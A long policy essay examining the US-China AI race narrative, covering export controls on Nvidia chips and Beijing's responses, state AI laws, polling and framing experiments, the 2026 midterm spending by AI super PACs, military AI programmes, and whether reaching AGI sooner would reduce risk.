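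Abiri's evidence that regulation can help innovation comes largely from environmental law. He overstates the role of environmental standards when he writes that they created Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, since both companies also benefited from generous subsidies. A research review he cites supports the more cautious conclusion that environmental rules usually have small effects on competitiveness. If AI rules are similar, deregulation would do little to speed up American AI development.

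His third objection is that deregulation creates security threats. He worries about cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, then about help with biological weapons, and in the long term about AGI that nobody can control. This is the most persuasive part of his argument when the risks begin in American laboratories. It is weaker for models that anyone can download, because American rules would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model only months behind.

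Abiri sees a similar but milder process in Beijing. In July 2023 the Chinese government finished its rules for generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) and dropped a licensing requirement from the draft. It kept political censorship, security assessments and a duty to register algorithms. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor he cites, argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. But the government might have made the same changes only to speed up economic growth, not to beat the United States.

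### One race, opposite chip policies

Washington has used the race to justify both withholding chips from China and selling chips to it. Biden's officials wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first, so they restricted the chips needed to train frontier models. Sacks said winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", and argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less reason to build its own. Nvidia agreed, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let it sell a more powerful chip in China. Phenomenal World (2025) links the change partly to American technology companies, which had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for buyers abroad.

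One explanation is that the race gives people a respectable reason for policies they already want. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research group New America who is not related to the White House adviser of the same surname, told Transformer it was an "open secret" that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer quoted by ArcaMax, considers the competition real but says people use the narrative to "unlock" other policies.

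The two administrations may also have sincerely disagreed about what winning requires. Denying China compute makes sense if AGI is near and decisive, but market share matters more if AGI is far away, as Krishnan believes. Cold War politicians who agreed about the Soviet threat likewise disagreed about whether to trade with Moscow. The opposite chip policies therefore show that the idea of a race with China does little to determine policy, which depends on what people think the race is for.

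The narrative probably made little difference to what Facebook and OpenAI sought from Washington, although it may have helped them get it. Facebook would have opposed a break-up even if China had no technology industry, and OpenAI would want free use of copyrighted books in any case. The chip controls, by contrast, cost powerful American companies billions of dollars in sales, so commercial lobbying cannot easily explain them, and fear of Chinese AI is a much more plausible cause.

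### The fights over state laws

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for catastrophic dangers before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly, he said, because it singled out the largest models without considering how people would use them. Opponents had also warned of harm to start-ups and open-weight models, and Newsom had reason to protect an industry based in his state. The China argument may have helped the campaign against the bill, but nothing in the public record shows that it was decisive.

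Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Lawfare, an online legal publication, quotes a trade association leader who called the moratorium "important in the race against China" and advertisements that said "we can't let China get the upper hand". American Edge, a group that Meta funds, also ran advertisements about the race. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Child-safety campaigners and Republican governors had opposed it, and the argument about competing with China did not outweigh their objections.

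Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that described a race with adversaries for supremacy and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal state laws. Newsom had already signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act that month. Both laws are weaker than SB 1047, so industry opposition may have limited what passed, even though it did not prevent regulation.

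Even people close to the White House were divided. In June 2026 Sacks, who had left office, said that America could lose the race if it required approval for new models as it does for medicines. *People around the world see a winner on AI* notes that barely a month earlier a senior White House economic adviser had said the administration was considering such a requirement.

### What race talk does to public opinion

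Most Americans think it is important for the United States to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at 6 or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry reflects general attitudes to China more than fears about AI. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, and only 22 percent said American leadership in AI was not too important or not at all important.

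Answers change when the question includes a trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. In 2024, TIME reported that a large majority of voters in both parties doubted the argument for racing ahead without regulation. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result, but a coalition of artists and writers commissioned that poll while campaigning for AI rules. People can want both leadership and safety without contradicting themselves, so a politician can find public support for either by choosing which question to ask.

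Only an experiment can show whether race talk changes minds, and the one that comes closest dates from the early years of the narrative. For *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told all their respondents that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. They then randomly assigned people to read one of three short articles or none. One article said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Musk on the danger of a catastrophic war. The third warned of the same danger and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all humanity.

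Respondents then said whether America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly supported both. The article about staying ahead had little effect. Only the article quoting Musk had a larger effect, reducing support for military investment by 27 percent.

This suggests that warnings about a race can change opinion more than calls to win one. But everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had already heard that the race was beginning, so the results cannot show the effect of that claim alone. People who already believed it may also have had little room to become more competitive.

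More recent experiments test related questions. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, by Zhang and Zu, asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology, and varied who owned it. Average support for an advanced technology was 3.5 when the owner was American, 2.9 when it came from a friendly country and 2.6 when it came from a competitor. This small pilot study measures suspicion of foreign products more than enthusiasm for a race. *Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer, 2024) found people in Britain, Taiwan and Israel more willing to bear economic costs when facing an adversary's technology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had people in seven countries choose between randomly generated sets of AI rules. They tended to prefer safety to innovation, but the study did not vary whether they heard about a race.

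No published experiment appears to have compared support for the same AI safety law with and without a claim that China is racing. Experiments also don't seem to have tested legislators, whose reactions matter more than the public's for most AI policy. The belief that race talk persuades people in Washington rests mainly on what insiders say and on how often lobbyists use it.

### The 2026 elections

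The industry also tried to influence who sat in Congress. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Its most prominent target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that supports AI safety rules, spent $21.3 million for and against him, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June but said the spending had drawn attention to AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that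 the AI groups, facing hostility from voters in both parties, had changed their tactics by the autumn. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races.

The November results were poor for the industry. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI groups together backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, spending $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Much of that money probably came from the crypto groups, because the AI groups had spent so little on close races by late October. The two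 industries also backed many winners, but mostly in safe seats (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

Voters did not necessarily reject the race narrative. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republican candidates were likely to struggle whoever paid for their advertisements. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some Democratic victories to anger over data centres, which is a local grievance more than an opinion about China. The elections do show that money and appeals to national competition could not make the industry's agenda popular.

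Trump kept to the same message after his party's defeat. On 4 December he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world and said that whoever first achieved superiority in AI would win the technological race, according to Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026, in Russian).

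## Has American pressure made China race harder?

If talk of a race is self-fulfilling, American moves should prompt Chinese moves towards AGI. Export controls are the best test of this, because no other American policy has put as much pressure on Chinese AI. Beijing has clearly responded to them, but mostly with measures on chips and minerals, and it had started several of its chip programmes years before the controls.

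### How the controls began

The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, parts for its supercomputers, or equipment for its advanced chip factories. Those seeking to equip Chinese-owned factories could expect a refusal. Advanced factories were those making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean finer circuits) or advanced memory. Americans also needed a licence to help run such a factory.

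The official reasons for the 2022 export controls were weapons, military planning and human rights abuses, according to the announcement by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). One official quoted there also mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. In a speech a few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats that speech as the start of the policy. At the time, few people in Washington were talking about a race to AGI.

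Regulators score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, just above the 2022 limit of 4,800. The rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for China, versions of its best chips that had slower connections but kept most of the computing power. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

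In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test and extended the rules to some weaker chips. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a score of about 2,370 and fast memory that makes it good at running models. In December 2024 the Bureau restricted the fast memory itself, along with more chipmaking equipment produced outside the United States. It also added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

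Regulators often closed gaps that companies had already used. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had connected an advanced factory to an older one with a bridge that carried silicon wafers. Equipment sold legally to the older factory could therefore serve the advanced one, until regulators told exporters in the 2024 update to check for such connections.

### Reversals, and the rules in late 2026

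In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but allowed them in July after lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

Trump went further in December, when he said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the original limit. Since January 2026 the Bureau has considered H200 licences case by case. The chips must pass through the United States, where they are subject to a 25 percent tariff. The Bureau approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's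 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips more easily than they could buy them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek rented banned A100s through third parties. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million. That is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model.

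The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent a powerful chip in Malaysia, even though it is still willing in principle to license the same chip for shipment to China.

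### What China did, and when

The table sets the main Chinese measures beside the American events that came before them. An earlier American event is not necessarily a cause.

| Date | Chinese measure | American event before it | How well the event explains the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First national chip fund, about 139 billion yuan | No controls on AI chips | Not at all |
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing | Curbs on Intel chips for Chinese supercomputers, earlier that year | Hardly; the plan was already in preparation |
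| October 2018 | Huawei announces its Ascend AI chips | Temporary ban on selling parts to ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, in April | Hardly; a new chip takes more than six months to design |
| October 2019 | Second chip fund, about 204 billion yuan | Huawei's addition to the Entity List in May | Partly |
| September 2023 | Huawei phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip | Rules that cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese chipmaker in 2020 | Well |
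| May 2024 | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan | Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Partly |
| December 2024 | New limits on mineral exports | Tighter chip controls that month | Very well |
| January 2025 | Bank of China promises 1 trillion yuan for AI | Stargate, an American data-centre project, that week | Poorly |
| Summer 2025 | Officials discourage purchases of the H20 | Washington allows H20 sales, and an official insults the buyers | Partly |
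| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths | Rule extending American restrictions to subsidiaries, in September | Well |
| 2026 | Travel limits on AI staff | Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded start-up | Partly |
| 2026 | Limits on imports of the H200 | Washington allows H200 sales | Poorly |

China wanted to make its own chips long before the 2022 controls. Made in China 2025 aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and basic materials by 2025. By 2019, Huawei was selling AI chips it had designed, although a Taiwanese company, TSMC, made them. But Washington had also acted against ZTE and Huawei before 2022, so the second chip fund does not show what Beijing would have spent without American pressure.

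The sizes of the funds give a rough idea of how much the later controls added. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been worth about 300 billion yuan, but it was worth 344 billion, about 15 percent more. That is consistent with the controls having sped up a programme that was going to expand anyway, but three funds are far too few to establish a trend, and many local governments and companies spent money outside them.

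American export controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers by making Nvidia an unreliable supplier, and this may have helped them more than the increase in state funding. Before the controls, Alibaba and Tencent could buy Nvidia's chips, which were better and came with software their engineers already knew. Subsidies could help Huawei make an alternative, but they gave Alibaba and Tencent, which compete with Huawei, little reason to use it.

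Huawei's 2023 phone shows how hard it is to attribute a particular advance to the controls. SMIC made the phone's 7-nanometre processor without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which it could not buy. Instead, it used older machines and printed each dense pattern in several simpler exposures. The October 2022 rules did not prompt this method. TSMC had used it before, and the research firm TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. Huawei's loss of access to TSMC in 2020 better explains why it turned to SMIC.

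The Bank of China is a state-owned commercial bank, not the central bank, so its AI programme is less of a national mobilisation than it sounds. It promised at least 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years in loans and other finance to companies along the AI supply chain. That is about 1 percent of its existing loans each year. The bank announced the programme in the same week that OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, but it is unlikely to have devised a five-year programme in response within a few days.

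### Retaliation and self-reliance

Chinese controls on minerals follow American actions much more closely. When Washington tightened its chip controls in December 2024, Beijing quickly restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users, as The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes. It also opened an investigation into a four-year-old Nvidia acquisition. On 30 September 2025 Washington published a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already subject to them. Nine days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons.

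Both sides then suspended these measures for a year after Trump and Xi reached a trade deal. In November 2026 they extended the suspensions at almost the same time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the subsidiaries rule until 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that Beijing extended its suspension by two months on 9 November. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that a separate set of Chinese mineral restrictions is suspended until 27 January.

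Those measures are ordinary retaliation, and Beijing relaxes them when it gets something in return. But it did not relax its drive to replace American chips when Washington offered better ones. It restricted their purchase instead.

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in a television interview that the United States was letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again because he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the remark angered Chinese officials, who quickly told developers not to buy the chip. It also explains that talk of addiction is so offensive in China because foreign warships forced the country to accept opium imports in the nineteenth century. A few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

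This comes closest to a case in which American words, rather than restrictions, changed Chinese behaviour, since American policy was becoming more generous when Lutnick spoke. But Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei, so the insult may have hastened a decision that officials were already inclined to make. The decision left Chinese companies with fewer good chips, which would be surprising if China were racing to AGI.

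Beijing treated the H200 in much the same way. In July 2026 an American commerce official told Congress that very few had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, received their first deliveries in August. China required each company to keep most of its American-approved allowance, up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

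About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong by November because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is nearly 300 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Chinese companies badly wanted H200s. A server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland in late October, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow.

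A government determined to reach AGI first would have a strong reason to let those chips in. But a government that restricts them could still be planning for a longer race, accepting slower progress now so that Washington could not cut off its supply later. The limits are also only partial. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s to train models, but should give Chinese chips priority for running them. That division would suit a government that wants both good models and guaranteed customers for its chipmakers.

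### Did the controls backfire?

Critics think the controls have hardened the rivalry and given China a reason to stop relying on American technology. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which the United States takes harsher measures to hold back Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. China's controls on mineral exports fit this account well. The part about Taiwan is a warning about what might happen, and nothing in the chip rules and responses so far supports it.

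Graylin thinks the controls have spurred China to build its own chips, though he accepts that they have limited Huawei and SMIC in the short term and that Chinese alternatives remain one or two generations behind. He adds that as China comes to depend less on American technology, Washington has less to offer or withhold in later negotiations.

Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's success discredits the controls, because the company either did without American chips, which would make the controls pointless, or bought them illegally, which would mean the controls had failed. But DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023, so its account fits neither explanation. Controls can also slow a country down without stopping it. A company that has to use fewer chips, pay smugglers or rewrite its software is worse off even if it eventually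 releases an excellent model.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was pursuing self-reliance anyway, so the United States gave up little by refusing to sell. They often cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to flatter American policy and who said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also argues that selling H200s gives China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, and so helps it develop better frontier models.

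The high prices of late 2026 show that advanced chips are scarce in China, but they are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because Beijing's own import limits caused part of that scarcity. Graylin says China is slowing down its own AI developers.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Suppose the controls immediately reduce China's compute to a fraction f of what it would have been, but raise its annual growth from g to h because domestic chipmakers work harder. China's compute reaches the level it would have had without controls after

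t = ln(1/f) / ln((1 + h) / (1 + g)) years.

If export controls halve China's compute but raise its growth from 40 to 60 percent a year, they start to backfire after about five years, when China has more compute than it would have had without them. If growth rises only to 45 percent, that takes about 20 years. Nobody knows the real values, but the sooner someone expects AGI, the less a later backfire should worry them.

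Export controls can preserve an American lead by leaving China with less compute, as intended, and still provoke China to race by convincing its leaders that Washington is trying to keep their country down. There is good evidence that the controls made China race harder on chips, but much weaker evidence that they did so on AGI. The Politburo called for attention to general AI six months after the first controls, but also five months after ChatGPT's release, which is the more natural explanation.

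### Has China centralised its compute or closed its research?

The Chinese state could want independence from American chips whether or not AGI is possible. It needs processors for cars, phones and weapons, and it has seen Washington cut off Huawei. If the state were leading a push for AGI, officials would probably give the best chips to one or two teams and stop them from publishing their findings.

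Chinese officials have not visibly concentrated AI chips in a single national project. They ration imported H200s, which gives them some control over who can train large models, but they have spread the chips among companies. Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000. In July, Beijing was prepared to approve somewhat under 200,000 in total, which could have supplied a very large national project if officials had wanted one.

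The Chinese government also did not treat AI spending as an emergency after the shock of DeepSeek. Xi tried to slow investment in 2025, because officials feared that too many similar AI products would lead to price wars. Phenomenal World reports that many new data centres were partly idle. It puts expected Chinese AI spending that year at $98 billion, while four American companies alone were spending $320 billion. Chinese officials had also played little part in the breakthrough that caused the shock. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025.

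The state has since become more involved, pressing some leading developers to make their models work well on Chinese chips before release. That work takes engineers' time and may delay a model, so the pressure is better evidence of a policy to promote Chinese chips than of a hurry to reach AGI.

China has restricted its AI researchers' travel much more than their research. Since the start of 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to go abroad. In September officials began telling some executives that their spouses and children needed it too, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. New rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop anyone who endangers "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national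 security'* (2026) quotes a Singaporean political scientist who warns that officials can define such offences vaguely.

China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). Putting AI engineers in the same category suggests Beijing now sees them as a strategic asset. This is the best evidence that China is moving towards a more closed, state-controlled AI effort.

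But officials had a more immediate worry about losing companies and engineers to rich American buyers. Meta had bought Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, for $2 billion, and Beijing eventually made it undo the deal. Fear of such losses would justify travel limits even if nobody in the government believed in AGI. That fear is a response to American money more than to American race talk or export controls. The limits may predate the Manus deal, since the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were advising AI leaders not to visit the United States.

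Chinese developers still publish a great deal. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model in October 2026, a month after the new travel rules took effect, and Chinese companies usually publish detailed technical papers with their major models. A government that wanted to hide its progress towards AGI would have to stop these publications, even if it also restricted its engineers' travel. In September the internet regulator was instead investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, InternetUA reported.

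American pressure has made China work harder on chips, but it has not produced any visible state project to reach AGI first. If Xi still adopted that goal in the 2030s, he could use a domestic chip industry that export controls had helped to build, and the United States would have fewer ways to slow him down.

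## Would the rivalry exist without the race narrative?

The United States and China were military rivals long before either had a language model. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups in response. People who think the race narrative only describes an existing rivalry can point to this history.

### Why the two countries might compete anyway

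No world government exists to protect states or enforce their rivals' promises, so each state has to worry about what a stronger rival could do to it, however friendly that rival sounds today. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued from this premise in a 2001 book that if China kept growing, it would try to dominate Asia and the United States would try to stop it. His prediction came 16 years before China's AI plan and doesn't depend on AI.

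AI can help find submarines, guide drones and break into computers, so both armed forces would want it even if politicians never spoke of a race. Both also have a possible war over Taiwan to prepare for. The two governments would also quarrel over trade. Trump's 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods were mainly about China's subsidies and its treatment of foreign companies' technology, not AGI.

A rival may also exploit restraint. President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly built a vast programme. China could likewise use an American pause in AI to catch up. But the Soviet programme never gave Moscow dominance over anyone, so American restraint did the United States little harm. A pause in AI would be disastrous only if the technology would give one country dominance, which is the most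 doubtful part of the race narrative.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that China has good reason to feel insecure because the United States is likely to reach AGI first. He points to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system that runs firewalls. He expected China to lack an equivalent for at least six months. Ferguson suggests that Xi might act before America could use such a model against him, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. He infers this from China's position and cites no sign that Xi has such a plan.

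### Military AI on both sides

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation provides modern vehicles and weapons, informatisation connects them through networks, and intelligentisation adds AI. In an "intelligentised" war, software would combine data from many sensors, find weak points in the enemy's command and communications, and help officers strike them quickly.

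The PLA is spending money on this idea. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools to detect American ships and submarines, counter American satellites, and produce and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

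Most of these requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were experiments, and they can't tell which ones produced equipment that the PLA adopted. The collection also leaves out classified projects.

These requests are the clearest sign so far of an arms race in the strict sense. But the PLA was responding to American ships and satellites, which would worry it even if nobody in Washington had mentioned AGI.

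The PLA has other reasons to want AI. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) argues that Xi hopes machines will make up for commanders he doesn't trust. Five of the six men he appointed in 2022 to the commission that runs the armed forces are gone. Chinese officers are also learning from the war in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the PLA is particularly interested in a Russian centre that develops drones and supports front-line units.

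Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" in July, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Yet the PLA's newspaper increasingly insists that human commanders must have the final say. Lim counted 45 articles making this point in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a faster rise than in the newspaper's overall AI coverage. These articles show what the PLA wants its officers to hear, but not how much control it would leave to machines in a war.

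The United States refers to China more openly in its programmes. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Replicator stalled and that the Pentagon folded it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025. The Pentagon then asked Congress to increase the group's annual budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). It also plans a separate command for autonomous warfare, which it aims to start operating in October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

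The Pentagon has reasons besides China. One official told DefenseScoop (2026) that fighting between drones in Ukraine had shown why American forces needed such weapons.

Most of this spending has little to do with AGI. The 2027 request for the Pentagon's drone programme is $53.6 billion, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. It includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion to keep supplies moving under attack. Only $4.5 billion, about 8 percent, is for "collaborative autonomy", or machines that work together. A drone that follows a tank after losing its radio link needs a small vision model, not AGI.

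Frontier models do have military uses, however. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and Palantir software helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. A month earlier, the Pentagon had issued an AI strategy with an "AI Model Parity" requirement. According to Ferguson, the aim is to put new models into military use within 30 days of public release. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, describes the requirement as part of a drive for wartime speed.

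A procurement notice described in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also shows the PLA's interest in using DeepSeek to control unmanned vehicles. But CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still lead in winning the PLA's AI contracts. Contracts may understate how much the PLA relies on companies like DeepSeek, because it can download open-weight models for free.

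Military demand therefore gives both governments a reason to want better general-purpose models, but it doesn't require either to reach AGI first. A better model may not make an army more effective. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks that American forces must overcome before they can transform themselves with AI.

### American companies racing one another

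Ferguson distinguishes the race between the two superpowers from a race among about five companies, of which perhaps only two matter. He compares the companies to the Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new and enormous market. Competition among them could keep AI development fast even if China made no progress.

OpenAI's early history supports this. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year, well before China announced its AI plan. When ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" because they feared for their search business. From 2023 to 2025, every frontier model was American, so a company that wanted the best model had to beat an American competitor.

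Commercial competition also puts pressure on safety, with or without China. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that companies once held back some models for many months before release, but that outside testing now usually lasts days or weeks. He accepts that this is partly because testers have become more practised. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies that let them relax their safeguards if other developers did so.

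The money comes mostly from investors who want a return. Ferguson considers a scenario in which companies spend $9 trillion on AI over five years. A 10 percent return would require $900 billion a year in profit, which he thinks would take $2.7 trillion in revenue. If investors decided that customers would never pay that much, development could slow sharply no matter how close China was. Companies might then cite the race to ask for public money, and whether they got it would be a good test of how much the narrative matters.

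Competition among companies explains the speed of American development better than it explains why the government allows it. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order that would have created a voluntary federal review of advanced models. Ferguson quotes him telling reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, which asked some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. He might have resisted the original order anyway, since his administration generally dislikes AI regulation. But the companies' race would be easier to restrain if opponents of regulation could not so readily cite competition with China.

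### Could reaching AGI sooner make relations more stable?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps begins her case for speed by arguing that reaching AGI sooner would leave less time for miscalculation. She argues that outsiders struggle to judge a rival's progress because it takes place in software and private data centres.

Kreps also expects AGI to help governments avoid mistakes. It could simulate how sanctions or a blockade might escalate, and rival governments that used similar simulations might expect similar consequences. She assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can roughly follow one another's progress through published tests and signs of how much compute each developer uses.

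A shorter period is safer only if haste doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Suppose each year before AGI carries a 2 percent chance of a disastrous crisis.

| Years until AGI | Risk each year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 4% | 34% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |

Halving a 20-year wait for AGI nearly halves the total risk, but the benefit disappears if haste doubles the annual risk. The possible gain is also much smaller if AGI is close. If Brundage's forecast of 2027 is right, there is little time left to save, and safety work may need every month of it.

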